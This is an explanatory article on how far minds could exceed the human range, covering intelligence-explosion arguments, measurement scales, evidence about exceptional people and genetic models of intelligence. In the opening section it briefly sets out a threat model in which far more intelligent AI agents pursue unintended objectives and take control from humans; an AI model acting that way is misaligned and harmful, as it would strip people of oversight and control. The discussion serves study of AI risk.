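# Upper bounds on intelligence: how far minds could exceed the human range

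## The claim and the different meanings of a ceiling on intelligence

Upper bounds on intelligence are limits on how capable any mind could be, whether human, animal or machine. Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many kinds of task. Few people doubt that limits exist, since a mind has to run on matter and energy. They disagree about how far the limits lie above the ablest people who have lived, such as the mathematician John von Neumann. Much of the interest comes from work on artificial intelligence, where a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of interest is usually called a superintelligence. Such a mind would be impossible if the limits were just above von Neumann's level.

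### The standard argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. His argument works only if intelligence can keep increasing beyond that of the cleverest human. Later writers have supported this assumption by noting that people differ greatly in what they can do although their brains are almost alike, and that evolution built those brains under constraints that engineers do not share.

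The best-known picture of the first reason comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *My Childhood Role Model* that in everyday life people imagine a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. He drew a longer line, with mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot and Einstein all near the left and a long empty stretch to the right. He placed the two humans almost together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ at most by small genetic adjustments. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

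Yudkowsky and Hofstadter may have had different quantities in mind. Yudkowsky was comparing brain designs, while Hofstadter's remark makes most sense as a claim about achievement, where the gap between Einstein and an ordinary person is enormous. The argument for better minds needs both observations. A tiny difference in design went with a huge difference in results, so larger changes in design might go with even larger differences in results. Scott Alexander (2016) wrote in *Superintelligence FAQ* that getting from the average human to Einstein took no evolutionary work, only random variation in structures that already existed.

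Variation in human intelligence shows only that the average person is well short of what the human design allows. The most intelligent people might already be close to that limit, just as the fastest sprinters may be near the limit of human legs, even though sprinters differ widely. So the case for minds far beyond Einstein depends heavily on the second reason, that a mind could be built to a different design.

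The main statements on this point agree closely. Muehlhauser's *Plenty of Room Above Us* (2011) described the human level not as a natural plateau but as the point evolution happened to reach, given how slowly neurons fire and how large a skull fits through a primate's birth canal. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, judged human abilities to be "nowhere near any sort of hard limit". He listed the brain's constraints as cell count, energy, signalling speed, memory, unreliable parts, and narrow channels for input and output. Machines could escape some or all of these. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss the practical ceiling in the first chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Problem*, by their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that there is no ceiling at the human level,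 that humans are a young species, and that evolution has only begun to explore the possible designs for a general intelligence. Giving an AI ten times the computing power can be a matter of connecting ten times as many chips, which is easier than evolving a wider birth canal for larger brains. David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wrote that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to arrive at or near the top of what is possible.

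The height of the ceiling matters for catastrophic risk because much of the worry about AI assumes a large gap between machine and human intelligence. Carlsmith's case starts from the idea that building agents much more intelligent than people is "playing with fire". Humans seem to control the planet in large part because of their intelligence, and much more intelligent agents pursuing objectives nobody intended might take that control away. Some writers compare our position to that of chimpanzees, whose fate humans now control. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight", since chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, and since people, unlike chimpanzees, can influence how their successors come about. A low ceiling would weaken the worry without removing it. Machines no cleverer than von Neumann could still be numerous and very fast,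 and Chalmers expects a modest gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed to produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. Good, however, thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

### Possible, how much better, and to what effect

Writers on both sides tend to conflate three questions: whether minds better than the best human ones are possible, how much better they could be, and how much more they could achieve as a result.

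Chalmers distinguishes the first two meanings with the terms AI+ and AI++. AI+ is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The standard argument makes a strong case that AI+ is possible. A copy of von Neumann's brain with a slightly larger working memory would probably qualify. The support for AI++ is much thinner, because neither of the two reasons is quantitative. The birth canal limited the size of the head, for example, but we can't infer from this how much intelligence a larger head would have added.

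What a better mind could get done depends on the world as well as on the mind. Chalmers observes that people care about particular capacities, such as doing science, winning wars or making peace, and that it is an open question which of these would rise along with whatever the machines were improving. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) go much further. They reject the idea of a line from mouse to Einstein because, they argue, nobody can define intelligence across species well enough to measure it on one dimension. They argue that power, the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters. Modern people have far more of it than their ancestors, with nearly the same brains, because they have more knowledge and better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting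 elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance makes some error unavoidable and people are already near that minimum.

That position is compatible with very high limits on intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, and they concede that a human partnered with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Carlsmith largely about how many important tasks resemble chess.

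### Six places where growth could stop

A ceiling is a level that nothing can pass, and it is always relative to the present human design, any biological brain, any physical computer, or the task itself. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can reach the task ceiling, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against that child.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) on AI systems that help to build their own successors, gives a finer list for machines, with six points at which this process might level off. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that favours the other side, and might find chaotic systems, or the behaviour of other agents, impossible to predict. Below that is the limit of intelligence per unit of resource.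 The solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion beyond it would be slow, so a mind the size of a galaxy is a very long way off, even if it would be more intelligent than one that runs on a single star.

The next two limits belong to particular technologies. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make far from the best use of its computation. Training data could impose another limit, because the data that exist, or that developers could gather in time, leave out much that people never put into words. Last, intelligence might stop rising before it reaches any of these limits because of some weakness in the AI that began the rise.

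Evidence about one of these ceilings is often no evidence about the others. If language models stopped improving next year for lack of data, that would not be evidence about the physical limits of computation. A proof that physics permits minds a million times more capable than ours would leave open whether anyone can find the algorithms. A self-improving AI might stop improving far below the limits of intelligence itself, and two such systems might stop at different levels. Ord notes that discussions of self-improving AI sometimes tacitly assume that the process would stop only at those limits, and then treat the result as omniscient or perfectly rational.

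Diminishing returns, where each further unit of input adds less than the one before, do not always produce a ceiling. Chalmers imagines a 10% gain in intelligence that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded for ever, those gains come to about 21%, so the ceiling in this case is low. But gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to a total that eventually passes any given level, even though each gain is smaller than the last.

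### IQ, Elo and the trouble with measuring

Saying how much more intelligent one mind is than another requires a scale, and no existing scale measures intelligence the way a ruler measures length.

An IQ score gives a person's rank on cognitive tests within a population. Test makers set the mean at 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, at 15 points, so a score of 130 is 2 SD above the mean and in roughly the top 2%. A person who scores 130 is not 30% smarter than average, as the psychologist Richard Haier (2014) explained in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, because such a percentage requires a scale with a true zero, and psychologists have none for intelligence. A rise from 100 to 103 is also not the same change as a rise from 133 to 136. Haier still calls IQ an interval scale, which strictly means that equal gaps in score are equal differences in intelligence.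 *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, a critique of how schools identify learning disabilities, is more consistent and treats the scores as ordinal at best, meaning that they rank people without showing how far apart they are.

Very high IQ scores also don't correspond to anyone's actual rank. On a bell curve, about one person in a billion scores at least 6 SD above the mean (IQ 190), and about one in a trillion scores at least 7 SD above it (IQ 205). *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* uses these figures to set its target for enhancement. The highest-ranked of the eight billion people now alive would score about 195. An IQ of 300 would be 13.3 SD above the mean, or one person in roughly 10<sup>40</sup>, but only about 10<sup>11</sup> people have ever lived. Because IQ measures only rank, "IQ 300" does not specify a level of ability. The same caution applies to any forecast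 stated as a gain in SDs, since it extrapolates from people who exist, and other evidence is needed to estimate what a mind far beyond that range could do.

An older kind of IQ score could easily exceed 200, but it is not comparable with modern scores. William Stern proposed in 1912 dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age, and testers then multiplied the result by 100, so a five-year-old who performed like a ten-year-old scored 200.

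The choice of scale alone can determine a forecast. Alexander invented two scales, warning readers that real IQ does not work this way, and supposed that machines gain two points a year on either one.

| | Everyday ladder | Evolutionary ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 30 |
| Chimpanzee | 30 | 60 |
| "Village idiot" | 60 | 90 |
| Average adult | 100 | 98 |
| Einstein | 200 | 100 |

Machines take fifty years to get from the average adult to Einstein on the everyday ladder, but one year on the evolutionary ladder. These figures, which come from the person who drew the ladder, quantify the disagreement between Hofstadter and Yudkowsky.

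Games allow something firmer, because the players can meet. An Elo rating places players on a scale where a fixed difference in points means fixed odds of winning. If players A and B have ratings *R<sub>A</sub>* and *R<sub>B</sub>*, the expected score of A per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

With a lead of 200 points, A can expect a score of 1/(1 + 10<sup>−0.5</sup>), or about 0.76, which means odds of a little over 3 to 1. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and 800 points means 100 to 1. Every additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so an Elo lead is a logarithm of the odds.

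Ord points out that the choice of scale changes how progress looks. Elo is based on a simpler model, the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every player a strength and sets the odds between two players equal to the ratio of their strengths. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, which means they have improved exponentially in strength. For example, a program that gains 40 Elo points a year doubles its odds against a fixed opponent about every three years. Both descriptions are correct, and Ord doubts that there is always a fact about which scale is the natural one. Chalmers had already seen the same problem in Good's argument. If the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, so he restricts it to measures that fit what people ordinarily mean by far greater intelligence.

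Taking a logarithm changes a curve's shape but cannot create or remove a ceiling, because if a quantity grows without bound, so does its logarithm. Ord calls two measures similar when either one growing without bound implies that the other does. Some pairs of measures are not similar. If a system's error rate falls from one task in ten to one in a hundred, then one in a thousand, and so on toward zero, the average run of tasks between failures grows without bound (10, 100, 1,000), while the share of correct answers approaches 100% (90%, 99%, 99.9%). If the failures ever stop, the first measure is infinite and the second is 100%. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where an early description had quantities going to infinity and physicists later traced the problem to the choice of coordinates.

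A widely used measure of AI progress is somewhat like the first of these. The evaluation group METR rates AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Ord points out that a system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer work in METR's test, but might still learn less efficiently than a person or lack creativity. Percentage scores can instead hide progress. A model whose score rises from 99% to 99.99% seems to have hit a ceiling, but it fails a hundred times less often, and a harder test might show plenty of room for improvement.

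## Von Neumann and other exceptional people

John von Neumann (1903–1957) made major contributions to mathematics, quantum mechanics, game theory and the design of computers. Writers on the limits of intelligence often cite him because colleagues who were among the most able people of their time thought he was far above them. No test result supports their judgment, so its weight as evidence depends on who these colleagues were and what they saw him do.

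### The testimony

*On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) quotes physicists who knew John von Neumann. The Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner listed great physicists he had known, including Max Planck, Werner Heisenberg, Paul Dirac and Albert Einstein, and said that none had a mind "as quick and acute" as von Neumann's. He had often said so in front of these men, he added, and nobody had ever disagreed. Enrico Fermi told his former student Herb Anderson that von Neumann could think faster than Fermi by as much as Fermi could think faster than Anderson. Hans Bethe thought von Neumann's brain indicated "another species, an evolution beyond man".

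The fourth, Herman Goldstine, was a mathematician who built computers with von Neumann. He wrote that von Neumann could read a book or article once and quote it word for word years later. Goldstine tested this by asking him how *A Tale of Two Cities* started. Von Neumann immediately began reciting the first chapter and continued until Goldstine stopped him ten or fifteen minutes later.

These are good witnesses, since all four knew von Neumann well and three won Nobel Prizes. But they were friends remembering a famous man, in some cases decades later. Goldstine published his story in 1972, and Wigner's memoirs came out in 1992, 35 years after von Neumann's death. The stories also vary. In another version of Fermi's remark, he was talking just about mental arithmetic, and *Life* magazine reported in 1957 that Bethe had only "sometimes wondered" about a superior species. Goldstine tested von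 Neumann only once, on one of the best-known openings in English fiction, and does not mention anyone checking the recitation against the book. Psychologists have never demonstrated a true photographic memory in anyone.

Most of the remarks about von Neumann concern his speed and recall, which colleagues can easily notice in conversation. Wigner wrote in his memoirs that Einstein's understanding went deeper than von Neumann's and that von Neumann never produced anything as original as relativity. In the 1920s von Neumann worked on David Hilbert's programme to prove that mathematics is free of contradictions, but in 1930 Kurt Gödel discovered that the programme could not succeed as Hilbert had conceived it. Von Neumann understood the result almost immediately and within weeks derived a second theorem from it, but Gödel had already found that one too.

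A ranking by achievement also looks different from Wigner's ranking by quickness. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau rated theoretical physicists on a logarithmic scale, with each class having ten times the impact of the class below. According to Hsu's Nautilus essay, *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, Landau put Heisenberg, Niels Bohr and Dirac in class 1 and gave Einstein 0.5, which implies about three times their impact. Wigner listed Heisenberg, Dirac and Einstein among people with slower minds than von Neumann's. Landau was ranking physicists, and much of von Neumann's best work was in other fields, but the fastest thinker in a group of physicists evidently need not contribute the most to physics.

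For a calculation about genes, Hsu guesses that a genius like von Neumann "might be +6 SD", or an IQ of 190. Von Neumann has no known IQ score, and no ordinary test could have given him a meaningful score that high.

### Testing eminent scientists

The psychologist Anne Roe gave difficult tests to 64 eminent scientists, most of them in their forties, for *The Making of a Scientist* (1952). They included the physicists Luis Alvarez and Julian Schwinger, the chemist Linus Pauling and the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Hsu reports that the median scores on both the verbal and the mathematical test were around +4 SD. He says most research scientists score around +2 SD or higher, so the eminent ones were outliers even in their own profession.

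The +4 SD figure is a rough estimate. On a bell curve, only about one person in 30,000 scores that high, so Roe would have needed results from hundreds of thousands of ordinary people on the same tests to confirm it directly. Instead, she estimated the equivalent IQs, and she warned that the conversion used statistical assumptions nobody had checked for her data. Her scientists certainly did very well on hard tests, but the true figure could easily be +3.5 or +4.5.

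Scores also depend on which test people take. Alvarez and William Shockley, who both later won Nobel Prizes, took an IQ test as boys for Lewis Terman's study of gifted children, and both scored too low to get in. Lubinski and Benbow (2006), in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, attribute this to the heavily verbal content of Terman's test and think a test of mathematical reasoning would have identified both boys.

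Roe also chose only people who had already succeeded, so her data can't show how many people with equally high scores achieved nothing unusual. To find that out, researchers have to choose people by their scores first and then follow what they achieve.

### Differences within the top 1%

The psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, and it has since enrolled more than 5,000 people. Because school tests are too easy to separate very able children from one another, Stanley's team gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American college entrance test designed for students four or five years older. A score of 500 on either the mathematical or the verbal half before age 13 put a child in roughly the top 1 in 200, and a score of 700 put them in the top 1 in 10,000.

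Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, followed 1,243 boys and 732 girls, all in the top 1%, for twenty years. At 13, the quarter with the highest mathematics scores averaged 620, and the lowest quarter averaged 455. The top quarter later earned more doctorates and patents than the lowest, and more of them won tenure at leading universities. In his Nautilus essay, Hsu puts the top group's advantage at six to one for patents, almost eight to one for tenure in a scientific or technical field at a top-50 university, and 18 to one for a doctorate in such a field. However, he describes the groups as fifths and places the top one at the 1-in-10,000 level, which is too high for a group that averaged 620.

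An 18-fold difference in results can come from a much smaller difference in ability. Suppose ability in two groups follows bell curves of the same width, with averages 1 SD apart, and an achievement requires a level 3 SD above the lower group's average. About 0.13% of the lower group will reach it, against 2.3% of the higher group, a ratio of 17 to one. Results can also differ widely when the effects of several abilities multiply. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a finding by Shockley that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. Shockley's explanation was that a scientific paper requires several abilities whose effects multiply. Someone 50% better at each of eight necessary steps would produce about 26 times as much.

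Learning speed is a more direct measure. Lubinski and Benbow report that students who scored 500 before age 13 could learn a full high-school course, such as chemistry, in three weeks at a summer programme. Those who scored 700 could learn at least twice as much in the same time. So a 50-fold difference in rarity, from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10,000, went with roughly a twofold difference in learning speed.

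People with higher scores still did better when the researchers changed the method. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports a comparison of more than 2,300 people by combined mathematical and verbal score, in which the top quarter of the top 1% again did better than the bottom quarter more than 25 years later. This may be simply because a high score gets a child into better schools and longer courses of study. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park and colleagues, 2008) tested part of this explanation by sorting 1,586 participants by highest degree. Among people with the same level of degree, the share with a patent or a scientific publication still rose with their score at age 13.

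Even people with extremely high test scores differ greatly in what they achieve. Lubinski and Benbow describe 320 participants whose mathematical or verbal scores were in the top 1 in 10,000. By early middle age, 44% had doctorates, 15% had at least one patent, and 7.5% had tenure at a research-intensive university. These rates are very high (about 1% of American adults hold a patent), but more than half of the group had no doctorate. One participant, Terence Tao, won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, at 31.

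The study has two further limits as evidence about ceilings. First, a university post goes to the best candidate even if the second-best is almost as good, so success in competition can keep rising with ability even when the absolute differences have become small. Patents and learning speed are less open to this objection. Second, the top 1 in 10,000 begins at about +3.7 SD, more than 2 SD below the level Hsu guessed for von Neumann, and the study has far too few people between those levels to describe what happens there.

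### Whether more ability stops helping

Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, reviewed the research and found little consistent support for the common belief that intelligence matters only up to some threshold, often an IQ of about 120, and that success beyond it depends on other things. The psychologist J. P. Guilford popularised a version of this idea about creativity but could not find a threshold in his own data. Several of the studies that did report one were small, and they put it at different levels.

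*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) is the largest direct test of a threshold. It compared ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life in four representative groups from the United States and Britain, totalling 48,558 people. For most outcomes, either results improved with ability in a straight line or ability made almost no difference. Ability accounted for between 0.2% and about a quarter of the differences between people, depending on the outcome. Allowing the line to bend, as it would at a threshold, explained only another 0.1% on average. However, a representative sample contains few extreme scorers. About 500 of these people would be in the top 1% and only about five in the top 1 in 10,000, so the result is convincing for an IQ of 130 but provides almost no evidence about 160. Jonathan Wai also co-wrote the 2005 comparison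 of quarters and the review of creativity, so these papers are not fully independent evidence against a threshold.

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) seems to show the opposite. Nearly all Swedish men of certain generations took a cognitive test at 18 or 19 for military service. Keuschnigg and his colleagues matched the scores of 59,000 of them with their earnings over 11 years around the age of 40. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

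Both results can be correct, because they answer different questions. Brown and his colleagues asked how well people of a given ability do in life. Keuschnigg and his colleagues asked how able people at a given level of success are. In a hypothetical group of 100 brilliant men and 900 able men, 60 of the brilliant men (60%) and 270 of the able men (30%) get good jobs. One in ten of these job-holders, chosen at random, is then promoted to a top job, so six brilliant and 27 able men reach the top. Brilliant men make up 18% of both those in top jobs and those left in good jobs, so ability plateaus between the two levels. Greater ability still helped, because a brilliant man had a 6% chance of a top job and an able man only 3%.

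Luck can even make average skill fall at the highest levels of success. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes simulations by Denrell and Liu in which each success makes the next more likely. The most successful individuals were less skilled on average than those just below them. Moderately skilled people are much more common than extremely skilled ones, so the lucky ones among them outnumber the extremely skilled at the top. Keuschnigg and his colleagues favour this kind of explanation, together with family background.

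The Swedish plateau may not be typical, though. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, looked for it in similar Finnish military records and found that ability rose more steeply near the top of the earnings scale. Terviö suggested reasons for the difference, such as how each country separates earnings from capital income or how seriously future top earners took the test, but called it a mystery. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024), in *Steeper at the Top*, then used records of more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway and again found no plateau. Men in the top 1% of earners scored on average 1 SD higher than men with median earnings.

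In *IQ matters more at the very top* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), the economist Tyler Cowen connected this finding with his claim that the top performers in virtually any field are extremely smart. That claim goes beyond the figures. If the median earner has an average IQ, the average man in the top 1% of earners has an IQ of about 115, which one person in six reaches. This figure is roughly the same in Sweden, Finland and Norway, and only the shape of the curve leading up to it differs.

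None of these records could reveal a ceiling near von Neumann's level. The Swedish and Finnish forces both summarise ability on a scale from 1 to 9, and by the standard definition of that scale the top 4% of people all get a 9, as von Neumann would have. High earnings are also a poor guide to exceptional intelligence, since many of the people Wigner listed had academic salaries.

### The best of two billion

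About two billion people were alive when von Neumann was a young man. How far above the average should the best of them have been, if ability follows a bell curve? A good estimate is the level *z* (in SDs) that exactly one person among *n* should exceed:

$$n \times P(Z > z) = 1, \qquad P(Z > z) \approx \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{z\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

One person in a billion is above +6 SD, so a population of two billion should include two such people. The best of them should be at about +6.1 SD.

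| Number of people | Level that one person should exceed | As an IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | +5.2 SD | 178 |
| 100 million | +5.6 SD | 184 |
| 2 billion | +6.1 SD | 192 |
| 8 billion | +6.3 SD | 195 |
| 100 billion (about everyone who has ever lived) | +6.7 SD | 201 |

Quadrupling the population raises the maximum by only about three IQ points, because the bell curve falls off so steeply this far from the mean. The smaller pools in the table matter because most people in von Neumann's youth had little schooling and no chance to become known for mathematics. If only 100 million people had that chance, we should expect the highest among them to be at +5.6 SD rather than +6.1.

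Hsu's guess of +6 SD is roughly what anyone would assign to the person they considered the cleverest in the world. IQ measures rank, so an IQ of about 190 means being the best of two billion people. Someone had to rank first, however far the limit of the human design was above that person.

A hard limit on human intelligence could easily have escaped notice. Suppose no human brain could pass +7 SD. Even without that limit, the bell curve predicts only 0.003 people above +7 in a population of two billion, and about 0.13 among everyone who has ever lived, so we would expect to see nobody above +7 whether or not the limit existed. A limit at +5 would be easier to notice, because about 570 of the two billion should be above that level, and the limit would crowd them together just below it.

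Wigner and Fermi described a large gap between von Neumann and other people of extraordinary ability. If they were right, the gap is some evidence that physicists of Fermi's calibre were not close to the limit for quick thinking, because people close to a shared limit should perform almost equally. Finalists in an Olympic sprint, for example, finish within a fraction of a second of one another. The gap does not show how close von Neumann was to the limit.

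Von Neumann's life proves that a brain that fits inside a human skull and runs on about 20 watts can do what he did. A machine would therefore not need, in principle, the resources of a data centre to match him. This is already a strong result for anyone interested in artificial minds, since engineers who built one such mind could presumably copy it.

Von Neumann's ability doesn't show that a mind could exceed his by as much as he exceeded a normal person. AI Impacts compares the differences between people with the differences between machines that have broken parts. Breaking a random part will often make a machine work worse, but that doesn't show how hard it would be to improve a machine in perfect order. If people differ mainly in how much has gone wrong in their brains, von Neumann's brain may have had very few faults, leaving little to repair. Hsu thinks instead that human gene variants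 could combine to produce someone as far beyond von Neumann as he was beyond a normal person, but his argument is based on genetics and doesn't depend on von Neumann having existed.

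## Genetic models and breeding experiments

Hsu's case for minds far beyond von Neumann's starts from the gene variants that people already carry. A variant is a place in the genome where people differ, or one of the versions found there. Hsu assumes only that very many variants influence intelligence and that each adds or subtracts a small fixed amount, regardless of which other variants a person has. Geneticists call this the additive model, and using it doesn't require knowing how any variant affects the brain.

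### Hsu's calculation

Suppose that 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally, and that each has a favourable and an unfavourable version. The number of favourable versions a person has is then like the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses. These totals cluster tightly around the average because good and bad luck mostly cancel out, and their spread grows only with the square root of the number of tosses. Hsu therefore takes one SD to be about √10,000, or 100, extra favourable variants. Von Neumann, at a guessed +6 SD, would have had about 600 more than the average person, and someone with all 10,000 would be about 100 SD above average.

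The result depends on there being a large number of variants. With nine variants of this kind, the best possible person would be at +3 SD, and one birth in 512 would produce one. With 10,000, the chance is about one in 10<sup>3010</sup>, so the fact that no such person has ever been born is not evidence against Hsu's claim.

### Where the 10,000 came from

Hsu and his colleagues used the DNA of several thousand people to estimate *N*, the number of genetic variants that affect intelligence. If the unfavourable versions have frequency *p*, two people whose scores are 1 SD apart should differ at about √(*pN*) more places in the genome than two people with equal scores. Hsu's estimate was about 40 more places. If *p* is between 0.1 and 0.2, this implies that *N* is between 8,000 and 16,000.

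The estimate was very noisy. Any two people in the sample differed at about 261,000 of the measured places, give or take 1,500, and Hsu was looking for an effect of 40 places. Averaging over many pairs reduces the noise, but he calculated that 50 to 100 places of noise remained, more than the effect itself. He therefore treats the result mainly as an upper bound, since many more than 10,000 variants should have produced a clear signal. That bound is loose, because even with 100,000 variants the expected signal would be only 100 to 140 places, not far above the noise. There is better evidence that the number of variants is large, because early searches for individual variants found few, which implies that most have tiny effects.

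The room for improvement depends on the square root of *N*, so an error in *N* changes it less than proportionally. If the true number were 2,500 instead of 10,000, the room would be half as large.

### Putting the frequency back

The coin-toss version assumes that favourable and unfavourable versions are equally common. Hsu leaves frequency out for simplicity, although he had just used frequencies of 0.1 to 0.2 to estimate *N*. The average person carries *Np* unfavourable variants, with an SD of √(*Np*(1 − *p*)), so removing all of them would produce a gain, in SDs, of

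$$\frac{Np}{\sqrt{Np(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{Np}{1-p}}$$

For 10,000 variants, the results are:

| Frequency of the unfavourable version | Number the average person carries | One SD | Room above the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 50 | 100 SD |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 40 | 50 SD |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 30 | 33 SD |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 10 SD |

If the unfavourable versions have a frequency of 0.1, the room for improvement is a third of what Hsu calculated. When they are rare, the average person already has the favourable version at almost every relevant place in the genome and so has less to gain. Hsu himself says that natural selection probably favoured intelligence in our ancestors for millions of years, which is a reason to expect unfavourable versions to be rare.

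Two other simplifications roughly cancel out. Counting both of a person's copies of each chromosome raises the 33 SD to 47. But the estimate also assumes equal effects, which is the most generous assumption possible. If effect sizes followed an exponential distribution, with many small effects and a few large ones, the figure would fall back to 33.

### From genes to test scores

These are SDs of genetic endowment, not of measured ability. Test scores also vary because of upbringing, illness, chance events in brain development and testing errors. Heritability (*h*<sup>2</sup>) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from genetic differences. Hsu puts it above one half for people who grew up in good conditions, and some twin studies estimate it at 0.7 or more. One genetic SD corresponds to *h* SDs of measured ability.

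If heritability is 0.5, one genetic SD equals about 0.71 measured SDs, or 10.6 IQ points, so the 33 genetic SDs become 24 measured SDs. If heritability is 0.8, they become 30. Both figures are far beyond any human being and beyond the range where IQ scores are meaningful.

Heritability also changes what von Neumann's ability implies about his genes. Someone with an extreme score has probably been lucky in the non-genetic influences on it as well as the genetic ones. The best estimate of the genetic part of a +6 SD score is *h*<sup>2</sup> × 6, which is +3 SD at a heritability of 0.5 and +4.8 SD at 0.8. At a heritability of 0.5, genetic copies of von Neumann who grew up in ordinary good homes would score +3 SD on average, a level reached by one person in 740. In the corrected model he would have carried about 870 unfavourable variants instead of the usual 1,000, so the 600 extra favourable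 variants in Hsu's sum become about 130. If the additive model holds over the whole range, von Neumann's genes were far from the best possible.

### A century of breeding maize

Breeders have taken several traits far outside their original range, and Hsu relies on their results. The longest experiment began at the University of Illinois in 1896, when C. G. Hopkins started selecting maize for the oil and protein in its kernels. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reviews the first 106 generations. Hopkins started with one variety, Burr's White. He and his successors kept separate lines for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein, and in each generation they bred from roughly the best fifth of the ears.

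After 61 generations the high-oil and low-oil lines were 34 original SDs apart, and the protein lines 19. The geneticist James Crow, whom Hsu quotes, gives 32 for oil. These gaps add the rise in the high lines to the fall in the low lines. Kernels were about 4.7% oil at the start, with an SD of about 0.4 percentage points, so the low line could fall by only about 11 SDs before reaching zero. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that it levelled off at almost 0%. The high line was still improving after 100 generations, when its kernels were 22.4% oil, roughly 43 original SDs above the starting point. That is further than the corrected model allows for human intelligence.

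The genetics of maize oil also resemble what Hsu supposes for intelligence. When researchers later crossed the high and low lines, they found at least 50 regions of the genome that contributed to the difference, none responsible for more than 2% of it. *Standing genetic variation as a major contributor to adaptation* reports a similar pattern in chickens from a long selection experiment in Virginia. Variants already present in the founding birds, most with small effects, accounted for a large part of the response to selection. A population can evidently contain the genetic variants needed to produce individuals quite unlike any of its members.

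However, maize had more room to improve. Dudley's estimates imply that the favourable versions of the oil variants were rare in Burr's White, with frequencies of about 0.20 to 0.25. If the favourable versions of 10,000 intelligence variants were equally rare, the formula above would give around 200 SD of room instead of 33. A trait can rise much further if natural selection has not already been raising it for a long time, and by Hsu's own account it has been raising intelligence.

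The variants in the original maize may not explain all of the gain either. Dudley also discusses new mutations, changes in farming and interactions between variants. When the breeders began adding nitrogen fertiliser in generation 53, the high-protein line's gain per generation nearly doubled. The evidence for interactions includes crosses between the lines, which often had less oil or protein than the average of their parents. A purely additive model does not predict this. Dudley also cites work on chickens in which one region of the genome had a major effect in one genetic background and none in another. Breeders who select in every generation adjust to such changes even if they don't know about them, because they pick from plants that actually grew. Someone who assembled the best predicted genome in a single step could not adjust in this way. The maize is therefore good evidence that selection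 can take a trait far beyond its historical range, but weaker evidence that we could calculate the best genome in advance.

As the high-oil line went from 16.1% to 22.4% oil, its starch fell from 43.5% to 33.6%. *Selection Response for Increased Grain Yield in Two High Oil Maize Synthetics* reports that more oil also went with lighter kernels and smaller harvests. Some of this is arithmetic, since a kernel with a larger share of oil must have a smaller share of something else, but a smaller harvest is a real loss.

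Hens are Hsu's other main example. Wild hens lay about one egg a month and farm hens almost one a day, a rate that probably no wild hen ever reached. Many modern hens have brittle bones and fractured breastbones, partly because so much of their calcium goes into eggshells. It is less certain that breeding for more eggs made the problem worse, because in some breeds the genes for laying many eggs have little connection with the genes for weak bones. Farm hens are also close to the maximum laying rate, since a hen needs about a day to form an egg.

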